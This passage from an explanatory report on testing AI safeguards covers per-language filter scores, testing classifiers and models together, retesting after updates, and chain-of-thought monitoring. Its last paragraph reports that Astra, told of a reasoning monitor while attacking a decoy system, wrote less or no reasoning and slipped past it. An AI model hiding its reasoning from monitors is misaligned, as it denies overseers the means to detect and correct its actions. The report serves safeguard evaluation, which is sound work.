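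Testers should also report results separately for each language. In its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI used benchmark prompts in multiple languages, which is better than testing only in English, but a serious weakness in one language may barely change the average. Suppose a filter catches 98% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Tamil. If 2% of the test is in Tamil and the rest is in English, the filter still catches 96.8% overall. The harmless examples should suit the language as well. A test in Persian, for example, should include ordinary words that contain zero-width non-joiners.

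### Testing the filter together with the model

The risk to the public depends on the filter and the model together. If the filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model answers 10%, the share that gets past both could be from 0% to 10%. It would be 1% if the failures were independent, and 10% if both failed on the same requests. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biological requests separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but only testing the two together can show whether this works.

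But a joint test can hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra's successor that rarely refused requests in a screening-evasion test when the biological classifiers were off. Every version with the full safeguards refused them. Testing only the complete system would have missed this fault, though the product would have looked far more dangerous than it was if SecureBio had tested only the model. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

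Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed which high-risk requests they refuse. A filter's results can change even if nobody alters the filter, because a new model may read a cipher that the old one could not.

When a monitor watches a model, the model itself takes the role of the adaptive attacker. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack an off-limits decoy system and measured how often a monitor that read only the chain of thought noticed. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra about the monitor in the prompt, without asking it to hide anything. Astra then wrote less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could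 also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.
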